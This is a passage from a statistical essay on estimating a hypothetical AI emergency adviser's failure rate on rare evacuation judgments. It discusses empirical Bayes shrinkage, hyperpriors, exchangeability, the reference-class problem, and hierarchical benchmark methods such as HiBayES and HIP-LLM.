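A Beta prior gives the same structure as the normal version. The failure probabilities have variance $\mu(1-\mu)/(\nu+1)$, and a single judgment has an average sampling variance of $\mu(1-\mu)\nu/(\nu+1)$. The second divided by the first is $\nu$. A large $\nu$ means that categories differ little compared with the noise in one judgment, so the estimate for one category should give a lot of weight to the others. In the baseball data, the 79% shrinkage corresponds to a prior strength $\nu$ of about 170 attempts, compared with the 45 each player had made.

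### Estimating the mean and the prior strength

The observed rates in categories A to E are 1.0%, 8.5%, 2.5%, 6.0% and 2.0%. Their plain average, 4.0%, is the estimate of $\mu$. Each category counts equally, which makes sense if F is one more draw from a distribution of categories. Weighting by the number of judgments would give category A, the adviser's best, 40% of the weight simply because the centre tested it most.

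The observed rates vary more than the true ones do, because sampling error adds to the real differences. On average,

$$\text{observed variance} = \tau^2 + \text{average sampling variance},$$

so the analyst can estimate $\tau^2$ by subtraction. In squared percentage points, the observed variance of the five rates is

$$\frac{(-3)^2 + 4.5^2 + (-1.5)^2 + 2^2 + (-2)^2}{4} \approx 9.9.$$

The sampling variance of each rate is approximately $\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/n_i$. It ranges from 0.25 for A, which has 400 judgments, to 5.6 for D, which has 100, and averages 2.6. The subtraction leaves $\tau^2 \approx 7.3$, so the true failure rates have a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. Setting this equal to the variance of a Beta distribution and solving for $\nu$ gives

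$$\nu = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{\tau^2} - 1 \approx \frac{4 \times 96}{7.3} - 1 \approx 52.$$

Rounding $\nu$ to 50 gives the prior Beta(2, 48).

In *Precise Model Benchmarking with Only a Few Observations*, Fogliato, Akpinar and colleagues (2024) do the same subtraction for language models' accuracy on different topics, but they measure each topic's distance from a regression prediction instead of from a common mean. They set negative results to zero. In the centre's case, a zero would make $\nu$ infinite and pool the categories completely. With few categories, a zero can occur by chance even when the true rates differ.

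Some researchers set the prior strength $\nu$ by hand. *DIAG* (2026), a method for producing training data in mathematics, takes the prior mean from the overall success rate across topics but fixes $\nu$ at a small constant. This avoids a noisy estimate of $\nu$ but doesn't use the data on how much topics differ.

### The estimate for evacuations

Adding F's eight successes to the prior gives the posterior Beta(2, 56). The adviser's estimated failure probability on evacuations is then 2/58, or 3.4%. The 95% upper bound is about 8%, compared with 31% from F's record alone. The chance that the next eight evacuation recommendations are all correct is 77%, compared with 53% under the flat prior.

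The same prior gives these estimates for all six categories:

| Category | Observed rate | Weight on own record | Estimate after shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (400 judgments) | 1.0% | 89% | 1.3% |
| B (200) | 8.5% | 80% | 7.6% |
| C (200) | 2.5% | 80% | 2.8% |
| D (100) | 6.0% | 67% | 5.3% |
| E (100) | 2.0% | 67% | 2.7% |
| F (8) | 0% | 14% | 3.4% |

The estimates for A to E change little. In F, the 50 imaginary judgments in the prior outweigh the 8 real ones by about six to one. If the centre had never scored an evacuation, the prior alone would have given a mean of 4% and an upper bound of 9.3%. Almost all of the improvement from 31% to 8% therefore comes from judgments about ambulances and other routine matters. If the adviser had got all eight evacuations wrong, the estimate would still be only 17%. Any emergency centre would stop using the adviser at that point, which suggests that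 nobody would trust this prior so firmly if the evidence went against it.

A strong prior can also decide a comparison when the data are inconclusive. In *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Longjohn, Gopalan and Casleton (2024) simulate two models on three tasks. The models are equally accurate on two of the tasks. On the smallest, which has 200 questions, model B is right 52.5% of the time and model A 50%. A bootstrap interval for the difference in average accuracy includes zero, while a Bayesian interval excludes it and correctly favours B. But the Bayesian analysis uses a prior that carries as much weight as about 4,000 questions per model and is centred on 52.5% for B and 50% for A, so it assumed from the start that B was better.

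### How uncertain the prior itself is

The calculation for F treats the mean of 4% and the strength of 50 as known, but the centre estimated both from five categories. The estimate of $\nu$ is especially unstable. Dividing the sum of squares by five instead of four, which would hardly matter with a hundred categories, raises $\nu$ from 52 to 71. Leaving out category B raises $\nu$ to 112 and lowers the mean to 2.9%.

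The table shows F's posterior for three values of $\nu$, with the prior mean held at 4%. The last column compares how probable the records of A to E are under each value.

| ν | Weight on F's own record | Mean for F | 95% upper bound for F | Likelihood relative to ν = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 44% | 2.2% | 9.2% | 0.10 |
| 50 | 14% | 3.4% | 8.1% | 1 |
| 200 | 4% | 3.8% | 6.3% | 0.25 |

The five categories make 50 the most plausible of the three, but they can't rule out 200, and the evidence against 10 is only moderate. A stronger prior raises the mean for F because the clean record has less influence. But it lowers the upper bound, because if categories hardly differ, F is unlikely to be much worse than the rest.

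The low mean at $\nu = 10$ is a little misleading, because a weak prior with a mean of 4% is quite different from ignorance. That prior, Beta(0.4, 9.6), puts most of its weight near zero, so it describes an adviser that is almost flawless in most categories and poor in a few. Eight correct answers then make it likely that F is one of the categories where the adviser is almost flawless.

The prior mean is uncertain too. It is the average of five rates with a standard deviation of 3.1 points, so its standard error is about 1.4 points. With $\nu$ at 50, lowering the prior mean by one standard error gives F an upper bound of about 6%, and raising it by one gives about 10%.

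A full *hierarchical model* takes this uncertainty into account. Like empirical Bayes, it assumes that the categories' failure probabilities come from a common distribution. But it gives $\mu$ and $\nu$ a prior of their own, called a *hyperprior*, instead of fixing them at their estimates, and averages the results for F over all plausible values. Suppose the centre keeps the mean at 4% and, before seeing the data, considers $\nu$ equally likely to be 10, 50 or 200. After all six records, the probabilities of these values are 8%, 74% and 18%. Averaging over them gives F a mean of 3.4% and an upper bound of 7.8%, slightly below the empirical Bayes bound because 200 ends up with more weight than 10. Letting the mean vary as well would widen the distribution for F.

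The difference from empirical Bayes is often larger. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* derives a correction for the normal model with a known common mean of zero and errors of variance 1. For a new measurement $z_0$, the posterior variance is not $w$ but approximately

$$w + \frac{2}{N-2}\,\big[z_0(1-w)\big]^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of other cases from which the analyst estimated the prior. With the baseball value of $w = 0.21$ and a measurement two standard errors from the mean, the correction makes the interval about 60% wider when there are 17 other cases. With five, it makes the interval three times as wide. A full Bayesian analysis with a flat hyperprior on the total variance gives exactly the same correction.

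*Universal priors* (Cannella, Teh and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for Poisson counts, a hierarchical estimator with a suitable hyperprior does nearly as well as one that uses the true prior. The extra error shrinks almost in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of categories, so the result is much less reassuring with five categories than with thousands.

Researchers use such models with very few groups. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a trial of whether language models help novices with laboratory work, in which participants succeeded or failed at each of five tasks. The researchers fitted models with and without partial pooling across the tasks, and chose a hierarchical one after comparing how well each predicted held-out observations.

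### Choosing a hyperprior for the spread

With few categories, the hyperprior on the spread can largely determine how much the model shrinks its estimates. *Prior distributions for variance parameters in hierarchical models* (Gelman, 2006) shows this with data on coaching for the SAT, an American college admissions test, in eight schools. The spread here is the standard deviation of the true coaching effects between schools. A uniform hyperprior on that standard deviation led to a posterior mostly below 20 points, with a tail of larger values. A conventional alternative, an inverse-gamma distribution on the variance, has most of its weight on standard deviations between 0.5 and 5 points. With this hyperprior, the posterior closely followed the hyperprior itself, and the estimates for individual schools shrank much more.

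Data can never rule out a spread of zero. Even if the categories were identical, the observed rates would differ by chance, so the likelihood stays above zero as the spread approaches zero. A hyperprior that puts enough weight near zero can therefore override the data. Gelman recommends a uniform hyperprior on the standard deviation unless there are fewer than about five groups. With only three of the eight schools, the uniform hyperprior left too much probability on implausibly large spreads. A half-Cauchy distribution, which has a broad peak at zero and a long, gently falling tail, removed most of that problem. Polson and Scott (2012), in *On the Half-Cauchy Prior for a Global Scale Parameter*, also argue that it should replace the inverse-gamma as the default.

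In simulations, *Selection of inverse gamma and half-t priors for hierarchical models* (2021) found that half-t priors, the family that includes the half-Cauchy, usually gave less biased estimates of the spread, but inverse-gamma priors gave shorter intervals with similar coverage.

The adviser's five categories are right at Gelman's borderline. If the prior mean is again 4%, the records of A to E are about 800 times less probable under complete pooling than under $\nu = 50$. A flat hyperprior on $\nu$ between zero and a million would still put nearly nine tenths of the posterior weight on values above 5,000, at which the categories are practically identical, because so much of the range lies above 5,000 that its width outweighs the poor fit. A flat hyperprior on the *standard deviation* of the failure rates would put only about 3% of the posterior weight on values of $\nu$ above 200. The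 choice of scale on which the hyperprior is flat therefore leads to nearly opposite conclusions about how much the categories differ.

Published analyses of AI benchmarks have used hyperpriors that favour strong pooling. Longjohn and colleagues fit a Beta-binomial hierarchical model to a benchmark of image tasks. They give each of the two Beta parameters an exponential hyperprior with a mean of 10,000, so the prior mean of $\nu$ is 20,000. They chose this hyperprior to allow a wide range of values, and it may do little harm when each task has tens of thousands of test questions. On the adviser's records, however, it would put most of the posterior weight on $\nu$ above 1,000 and lower the upper bound for evacuations to about 5%, with no additional evacuations to justify the lower bound.

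## What must be true of the task categories for this to be justified?

Every estimate that lowers the upper bound for evacuations to about 8% treats F as one more draw from the distribution that produced A to E. This assumes *exchangeability*. *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference* (Lindley and Novick, 1981) defines a set of units as exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint probability distribution. For the eight evacuations, this means the chance that only the third recommendation is wrong equals the chance that only the seventh is. A ninth evacuation belongs with these eight if all nine are exchangeable together.

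Exchangeable judgments need not be independent. They are independent only *given* the failure probability $p$, and because $p$ is unknown, each result is evidence about it. Under a flat prior on $p$, the adviser's first recommendation has a 50% chance of being right, but after eight correct ones the ninth has a 90% chance. If the assessor regarded the judgments as independent, the first eight would carry no information about the ninth.

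Exchangeable categories need not be alike. In 1972 the statistician Oscar Kempthorne objected to exchangeable priors for schools because schools differ widely. *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022), a blog post, argues that Kempthorne confused "exchangeable" with "identical". Categories with failure rates of 1% and 8.5% can be exchangeable, provided the assessor couldn't have said beforehand which would have the higher rate.

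A commenter on the post points out a drawback of assuming exchangeability, which is that the assessor commits in advance to ignoring the order of the results. If all 17 failures in category B came in the last month, the model makes the same prediction as if they had been scattered over years. An analyst who notices the pattern can drop the model, but the model's output won't reveal it.

### De Finetti's theorem

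The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed why exchangeability leads to the models used so far. In the version given by Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *De Finetti theorem*, an infinite sequence is exchangeable exactly when its distribution is a mixture of distributions under which the terms are independent and identically distributed. For judgments that are either right or wrong, the probability of a particular sequence of $n$ results with $r$ failures is then

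$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n) = \int_0^1 p^{r}(1-p)^{n-r}\,dG(p).$$

So an assessor who regards an endless series of evacuations as exchangeable must reason as if there were an unknown failure probability $p$ with prior $G$. But the theorem doesn't determine $G$, so it gives no reason to choose a Beta distribution or a mean of 4%. It also can't show that the evacuations are exchangeable.

The theorem is false for finite collections. Suppose an assessor is certain that exactly one of two recommendations will be wrong but has no idea which. The two are exchangeable, but no mixture over the error probability $p$ reproduces this belief, because ruling out two failures requires $p = 0$ and ruling out two successes requires $p = 1$.

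An approximate version holds when the collection is large. Diaconis and Freedman proved in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* that, for right-or-wrong results, the distribution of the first $k$ out of $n$ is within $4k/n$ of some mixture. As *A Third Information-Theoretic Approach* (2023) explains, their proof replaces a hypergeometric distribution with a binomial one. The two are close because drawing a few balls from a very full urn gives nearly the same results whether or not each ball is put back. With eight scored evacuations and a ninth to predict, $k = 9$, so the bound is 1% if the series contains 3,600 evacuations. If the adviser will handle only 15 before the centre replaces it, the bound is above 1 and guarantees nothing.

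The same problem arises when the units are categories. Failure probabilities can take any value between 0 and 1, and the bound for such quantities is $k(k-1)/n$, or $30/n$ for six categories, so a centre that can think of only 30 kinds of judgment again gets no guarantee. This is probably not the weakest point in the argument, because the theorem's conclusion fails for finite collections mainly when one failure makes the next less likely, and few people would expect that of an AI adviser.

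### Exchangeable judgments and exchangeable categories

Partial pooling assumes exchangeability both within and between categories. Within a category such as evacuations, past and future cases must be exchangeable with one another. Between categories, the six failure probabilities $p_A, \dots, p_F$ must have been exchangeable before anyone saw the records. *Am I Allowed a Hierarchy?* traces hierarchical models to the between-category assumption, since on one account anyone who believes the parameters are exchangeable already has a hierarchical prior.

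Exchangeability within a category gives a modest bound without any prior. If nine judgments are exchangeable and exactly one is wrong, the wrong one is equally likely to be any of the nine, so the chance of eight successes followed by a failure is at most 1/9. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (Mouzouni, 2026) bases a reliability measure on this kind of reasoning. The evaluator asks an AI system each question several times, checks the most frequent answer to each, and divides the number of these that are correct by the number of questions plus one. A record like F's would score 8/9, or 89%.

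That figure describes how the procedure performs on average over possible records, not the probability that the ninth recommendation is right given eight correct ones. An assessor can satisfy exchangeability while being certain that exactly one of the nine recommendations will be wrong. After eight correct ones, that assessor would be certain that the ninth is wrong.

Mouzouni also lists ways in which test items and later items can fail to be exchangeable. Testers may have picked the test items for their difficulty, an adversary may choose the later items, or the developer may update the system in between. For F, exchangeability would fail if the eight scored evacuations were all for floods and the ninth was for a chemical fire.

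Even if the evacuations are interchangeable, the categories may not be. If six categories are exchangeable, each has a 1 in 6 chance of being the one where the adviser does worst. A manager who thought, before seeing any results, that evacuations were more likely than that to be the worst category does not regard the categories as exchangeable. *Exchangeability, the ‘Histogram Theorem’* (2015) extends its results on inferring a population from a sample to cases where exchangeability holds within groups but not between them. If the emergency centre assumes exchangeability only within categories, it has just the eight evacuations to use, and the bound returns to 31%.

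### The premises of the argument

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, argue that a test score supports a conclusion beyond the test only together with further assumptions, which the analyst should state and defend. They borrow the image of a bridge with several spans, where one failing span can bring down the whole inference. To get from the adviser's records to an upper bound of 8%, the centre needs these:

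1. The panel marked all six categories correctly and by comparable standards.
2. Within each category, scored and future judgments are exchangeable.
3. Before the results came in, the six failure probabilities were exchangeable.
4. They behave like draws from an unlimited supply of categories, and so share a common distribution.
5. That distribution is roughly a Beta, and five categories are enough to estimate its mean and spread.

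The centre can do something about most of these assumptions by having a second panel re-mark a sample, choosing the routine cases to score at random, and trying other shapes and strengths for the prior. The exchangeability of the categories is much harder to check, because only F's own record bears on whether F belongs with the rest. Under the prior Beta(2, 48), the adviser has a 74% chance of making no errors in eight evacuations. An adviser that errs 10% of the time has a 43% chance, so a clean record is less than twice as likely under the prior.

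Image recognition gives reason for caution. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new pictures, although their ranking stayed the same. The centre wants to carry over an absolute failure rate, which transferred badly in that case, and evacuations differ from ambulance dispatch far more than the new pictures differed from the old ones.

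### What the assessor knows about F

Exchangeability depends on what the assessor knows. *BDA3 Chapter 5 Exercise 6*, a worked solution to a textbook problem, uses the divorce rates of eight American states. The reader knows that the states include Utah and Nevada, but not which rate belongs to which state. Given only that information, the eight rates are exchangeable, and seven of them are a reasonable guide to the last. Once the reader learns that the last is Nevada, long known for easy divorce, the rates are no longer exchangeable.

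An outside auditor who received six unlabelled records could treat them as exchangeable and properly estimate 3.4% for the one with eight judgments. The centre, like the reader who knows the state is Nevada, has more information. It knows that this record concerns evacuations, which it set apart because a mistake would be catastrophic. It also knows that an AI system may have had few evacuations to learn from. Both facts could bear on the failure rate.

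Another commenter on *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* argues that exchangeability is a choice about which information to use. Someone who knows only that a clinical trial comes from a large database can treat it as exchangeable with every trial there. If they learn that it is an early-stage trial, they can treat it as exchangeable with the other early-stage trials. This seems right, but a centre that chooses to ignore what F is about can't present the result as its best estimate for evacuations.

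### Exchangeability given covariates

The standard reply is to add the distinguishing facts to the model as variables, called covariates. Units are *conditionally exchangeable* if they are exchangeable once the assessor accounts for these covariates.

Lindley and Novick show how much can depend on this with a medical example. Half of 80 patients received a treatment, and 50% of them recovered, compared with 40% of the untreated patients. But among men, the recovery rates were 60% with treatment and 70% without, and among women they were 20% and 30%. Treated patients did better overall only because three quarters of them were men, who recovered more often with or without treatment. A new patient of either sex would do better without the treatment.

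They then keep the same numbers but change the treatment to a white variety of plant, recovery to a high yield, and men and women to tall and short plants. The farmer should plant the white variety, even though it does worse among both tall and short plants, because the variety affects how tall a plant grows. Since the two tables contain identical numbers, the decision has to depend on a judgment about which units the new one is exchangeable with, and which variables that judgment conditions on.

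For the adviser, the obvious covariates are stakes, difficulty and novelty. The model might let the prior mean $\mu_i$ of category $i$ depend on a covariate $x_i$:

$$\log\frac{\mu_i}{1-\mu_i} = \alpha + \beta x_i.$$

When the model includes a covariate, each category's estimate shrinks toward the value predicted for categories of its kind, and only the departures from that prediction have to be exchangeable. This addresses Kempthorne's objection about schools, since past records can serve as the covariate and there are plenty of schools of each kind. Other models allow a category to be left unpooled.

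It works less well for F. If $x_i$ is 1 for high-stakes categories and 0 for the rest, all five tested categories have $x_i = 0$. Their 1,000 judgments help to estimate $\alpha$ but give no information about $\beta$, the effect of high stakes, so the centre has to supply a value for $\beta$ itself. In the table, the prior strength stays at 50, and high stakes are assumed to multiply the prior mean of 4% by one, two or four.

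| Assumed effect of stakes | Prior mean for F | Chance of a clean record in 8 | Estimate for F | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 74% | 3.4% | 8% |
| Doubles the rate | 8% | 54% | 6.9% | 13% |
| Quadruples the rate | 16% | 27% | 13.8% | 22% |

The clean record is only 2.7 times as likely if stakes have no effect as it is if they quadruple the error rate, so an assessor who began with a firm view either way would keep it. Whether stakes change an AI system's error rate is an empirical question, but we can't answer it from these six records. A graded covariate such as difficulty would help if the tested categories covered a wide range and F fell inside it. If F is harder than all of them, the model has to extrapolate beyond the five points it was fitted to.

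### Which category does an evacuation belong to?

The centre chose the task categories, which raises what philosophers call the *reference-class problem*. A single case belongs to many groups, and its estimated probability depends on which group the estimator uses.

Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with a rodeo where only 10 of 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is both a Scout and a Canadian, and the only person who is. The probability that he didn't pay is 99% if he counts as a spectator, 10% as a Scout and 33% as a Canadian. (Taken literally, the figures prove that Alfred paid. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven payers unless one person is both. The example works if a few more spectators had paid.)

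Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem arises under any interpretation of probability. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) argues that a Bayesian can't avoid it by treating the adviser's failure probability as a degree of belief, because someone still has to decide which facts should constrain that belief.

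The next table shows how much the choice of the adviser's routine categories matters by repeating the earlier calculation of the prior with the same 1,000 judgments sorted in different ways. The last row supposes that category B contains two kinds of task, one with 15 failures in 100 judgments and the other with 2 in 100.

| Routine categories | Prior mean | Prior strength ν | Estimate for F | 95% upper bound |
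|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 4.0% | 50 | 3.4% | 8% |
| B and D merged | 3.3% | 42 | 2.8% | 7% |
| A, C and E merged | 5.4% | 55 | 4.7% | 10% |
| B split in two | 4.8% | 18 | 3.3% | 10% |

Merging the two worst categories makes evacuations look safer, because poor performance now counts once in the average instead of twice. Merging the three best makes them look less safe. These changes are moderate compared with the gap between 8% and 31%, but they result entirely from how the tasks are grouped. A centre that chose its categories after seeing the results could choose its answer from the range these changes produce.

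The centre could also split F. Suppose six of the eight evacuations were for floods and two for chemical fires, and the next is for a fire. From the two fire judgments alone, both correct, the upper bound on the failure probability is 78%. With the prior Beta(2, 48), it is 9%, close to the 8% for all eight evacuations together. Partial pooling thus gives a low bound even with little direct evidence, which is convenient but dangerous if the prior doesn't suit chemical fires.

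Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks for systems that make many predictions. If two models often disagree, we can look at the cases where one predicts a clearly higher probability than the other. At least one model's average prediction for those cases must be wrong, and comparing the predictions with actual outcomes shows which. Correcting that model reduces its squared error, and repeating the process soon brings the two models' predictions close together. By Roth and Tolbert's rough formula, about 34,000 cases are enough to make two fairly good models agree to within 5 percentage points on 95% of cases.

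Evacuations could all fall in the other 5%. If they make up one judgment in a thousand, the two models could disagree about all of them and still pass. By the same formula, shrinking the tolerance to 0.1%, which also demands much closer agreement, would take about 30 billion cases. Roth and Tolbert accept that their method doesn't solve the problem for individual cases, and F, with eight judgments, is close to an individual case.

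### Events without a precedent

Some writers conclude that no probability is worth stating for sufficiently unusual events. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues this about human extinction caused by AI, on the grounds that it has no usable reference class. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the risk by 2100 at 3% and the median expert forecaster put it at 0.38%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

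*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* uses a Bayesian framework to explain why such disagreements can last. If a pessimistic theory and an optimistic one both predict that nothing terrible will happen this year, an uneventful year has a likelihood ratio near 1 and barely changes the odds between them. More uneventful years don't help, so the conclusion continues to depend on the prior. The eight clean evacuations are a milder case of the same problem, as the factor of 2.7 shows.

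The best reply is that precedent comes in degrees, and *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* grants this. It quotes the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who pointed out that a Greek exit from the euro looked unique in 2015 but could also be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact large enough to threaten humanity, yet astronomers can estimate the risk because they have seen thousands of small impacts and have a physical model that connects size to frequency. Cities do evacuate, and a panel can score the advice, so F is far from lacking precedent altogether. But the centre has nothing like the astronomers' model to connect ambulance dispatch to evacuation.

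Anyone who refuses to pool on these grounds but accepts the eight evacuations as evidence about the ninth has also picked a reference class. Learning from experience always requires treating some past cases as exchangeable with the next one, so the sceptic can object only to this particular grouping.

*Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* proposes that people with rival views agree in advance on observable precursors of the disaster, and on which way each observation should move their estimates. The centre could try this with the smaller judgments that a recommendation to evacuate depends on, such as how high the river will rise and how long the roads will take to clear. If the adviser's supporters and critics agreed beforehand that errors in these judgments make a wrong recommendation more likely, the panel could score the judgments in every storm, including the many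 that end without an evacuation. The panel would still miss errors that arise only when the adviser weighs everything together to decide whether to evacuate the city.

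## How well have hierarchical models worked on AI evaluation data?

Since 2025, researchers have fitted hierarchical models to test results from real language models. Most of these tests have hundreds or thousands of scored answers and many failures, whereas the emergency centre has eight evacuations and no failures. The studies still show how much hierarchical models change an estimate, and one checks the methods against a known answer.

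### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, present a framework that they developed at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. If $\theta_j$ is the probability of a correct answer in domain $j$, the framework works with its log-odds. In the simplest version, these come from a common normal distribution:

$$\log\frac{\theta_j}{1-\theta_j} \sim \text{Normal}(m,\, s^2), \qquad s \sim \text{HalfNormal}(0.1).$$

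A small spread $s$ pulls the estimates for different domains together, as a large prior strength ν does in the Beta model. More complex versions nest benchmarks within domains, and domains within language models.

Luettgau and colleagues first applied a hierarchical model to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The hierarchical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 47% on coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% on reasoning (83% to 85%). They describe these intervals as much wider than the usual error bars, but they are comparing them with error bars that show only one standard error. Conventional 95% intervals would be 44% to 50% for coding and 83% to 85% for reasoning. With this many questions, the hierarchical model hardly changed the estimates.

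The hierarchical model did change the overall score. Averaging over all the answers gives 78%, which mostly reflects performance on reasoning because reasoning questions outnumber coding questions by five to one. The hierarchical model's overall score is midway between the scores for the two domains. That suits a user who splits their work evenly between coding and reasoning, but neither overall score is right for every user.

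The claim most relevant to the emergency centre is that HiBayES gives robust estimates with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. The relevant example uses GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. Luettgau and colleagues ran four language models, two of them at several levels of reasoning effort, with about ten attempts per task. On most tasks the language models either succeeded every time or failed every time, and a statistical model that gave each task its own success probability predicted the data better than one that didn't. But the data set contains 11,650 attempts, and Luettgau and colleagues didn't compare the estimates with known true values or discard most of the data to see whether the estimates changed. The UK AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* summary presents the framework as a way to evaluate models with less data, but these examples don't measure how much accuracy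 would be lost by doing so.

With few observations, the results depend heavily on the hyperprior for $s$. If $s$ is 0.1, a category one standard deviation worse than average fails 4.4% of the time instead of 4%. The adviser's routine categories differ far more than that. Fitting the simplest version to the adviser's six records gives an upper bound of about 6% for evacuations, compared with 8% under the Beta prior. In the GAIA analysis, Luettgau and colleagues use a half-normal five times as wide for some of the spreads. That choice would raise the evacuation bound to about 11%.

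### HIP-LLM

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues designed HIP-LLM to add two things that HiBayES lacks, an explicit operational profile and a way to express doubt about the prior. The model has three levels:

- Within category $j$ of domain $i$, the number of correct answers is binomial with success probability $\theta_{ij}$.
- All categories in a domain share a prior, Beta($\mu_i\nu_i$, $(1-\mu_i)\nu_i$). The mean $\mu_i$ has a Beta($a$, $b$) hyperprior and the strength $\nu_i$ has a Gamma($c$, $d$) hyperprior with mean $c/d$.
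- Weights from the operational profile combine the categories into a domain, and the domains into a figure for the whole system:

$$p_i = \sum_j \Omega_{ij}\,\theta_{ij}, \qquad p_L = \sum_i W_i\, p_i.$$

Here $\Omega_{ij}$ is the share of domain $i$'s tasks that fall in category $j$, and $W_i$ is domain $i$'s share of all tasks. The reliability over the next $n$ tasks is the posterior average of $p_L^n$.

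The assessor can state a range for each of $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ instead of a single value. The program then computes a posterior for many combinations and reports the lowest and highest results. For a simplified version with the adviser, suppose the centre lets the prior mean range from 2.6% to 5.4%, one standard error either side of 4%, and the prior strength from 10 to 200. The estimate for evacuations then ranges from 1.4% to 5.2%, and the upper bound from 4.5% to 11%.

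Turning a belief about reliability into ranges for $a$ and $b$ takes some care. In one example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues translate an expected reliability of 80% to 90% into $a$ between 8 and 18 and $b$ between 2 and 4. But those ranges also allow $a = 8$ with $b = 4$, which gives a prior mean of 67%. In their own experiments, $a$ and $b$ run from 1 to 12, so the highest prior mean is about 92%, which is below the 96% average for the adviser's routine categories. An assessor of a highly reliable system would need different ranges, and with eight observations the choice would matter a lot.

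HIP-LLM also treats domains as independent, so categories share information only within a domain, and failures in coding provide no information about law. The routine records can therefore lower the bound for evacuations only if the centre puts evacuations in the same domain as ambulance dispatch. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave this choice to the assessor.

### How much the task mix matters

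The operational profile had a large effect on estimated reliability for one of the four models tested. GPT-4o answered 91% of questions correctly on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, but only 55% on RACE-H, a set of multiple-choice questions from school reading exams. Both datasets belong to the reasoning domain. GPT-4o's reliability in that domain is about 87% if RACE-H questions make up 10% of the tasks, and 59% if they make up 90%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, the same change lowers reliability only from 89% to 85%.

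The 55% score may be wrong, because elsewhere in the paper Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues rank GPT-4o second of the four models on RACE-H, and 55% would put it last by a wide margin. The general point about the task mix doesn't depend on this score.

### A test against a known answer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also ran a synthetic test, generating results from true success rates they had chosen. The simulated system had two domains of two categories each, and a true overall reliability of 0.5860. In the small-sample version, the four categories had 100, 500, 1,000 and 300 observations. The table shows the results when each method used the true operational profile.

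| Method | Estimate | Error | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pooling, flat priors | 0.5782 | 0.0078 | 0.549 to 0.606 |
| No pooling, priors centred on the true rates | 0.5796 | 0.0064 | 0.554 to 0.604 |
| HiBayES | 0.5750 | 0.0110 | 0.546 to 0.601 |
| HIP-LLM | 0.5738 to 0.5816 | 0.0044 to 0.0122 | 0.545 to 0.610 |

HiBayES had a larger error than the unpooled estimates. This can happen because shrinkage biases the estimate for each category, and these biases may not cancel in a weighted average. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also warn that partial pooling can add bias when data are scarce.

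I wouldn't be right to call this a defeat for pooling, though.

The difference between 0.0110 and 0.0078 is about a fifth of the standard error implied by the intervals, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues report only one simulated data set for each sample size. With the large sample, the unpooled method had a larger error with the true profile (0.0068) than with a deliberately distorted one (0.0027), which can only be due to chance. Some of HIP-LLM's medians in the large-sample table lie outside their 90% intervals, which is impossible, so the table must contain a mistake. The second row of the small-sample table is not a fair comparison either, because its priors already contained the answer.

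A better test would repeat the simulation thousands of times and count how often each interval contained the true value. It would also report the error in the smallest category, because the emergency centre can learn little about evacuations from the error in the overall average.

### Few attempts at many tasks

Coding tests often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. This probability is hard to estimate for difficult tasks. A model that solves a task 1% of the time will usually fail all of its first ten attempts, but it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred.

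Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, in *Estimating Pass@k from Fewer Samples with Hierarchical Bayesian Priors*, use empirical Bayes to reduce the number of attempts needed. They fit the prior to all the tasks in a benchmark and predict what further attempts at each task would achieve. With a Beta($a$, $b$) prior and $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the prediction is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \prod_{i=0}^{k-1} \frac{b+n-c+i}{a+b+n+i}.$$

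If we count failures instead of successes, the same formula gives the chance of at least one error in the next $k$ judgments. For the adviser, the prior Beta(2, 48) and eight evacuations without an error give a 72% chance of at least one error in the next fifty evacuations. However, a coding benchmark has many more tasks to learn the prior from than the centre has categories.

Verine and colleagues tested the approach on the coding benchmarks CodeContests, MBPP and HumanEval. They found that adding a separate probability that a task is impossible for the model was particularly informative on data where many tasks had success probabilities close to zero. The equivalent for the adviser would be a probability that it never errs in a given category. If the centre gave this a prior probability of 30%, the eight error-free evacuations would raise it to 37%, and the estimated failure probability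 would fall from 3.4% to 2.2%. Eight evacuations can't show whether the 30% was reasonable, and the adviser has made errors in all five of its well-tested categories.

Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a hierarchical model for pass@k over a whole benchmark and say it is unclear how to build a conventional interval for that metric.

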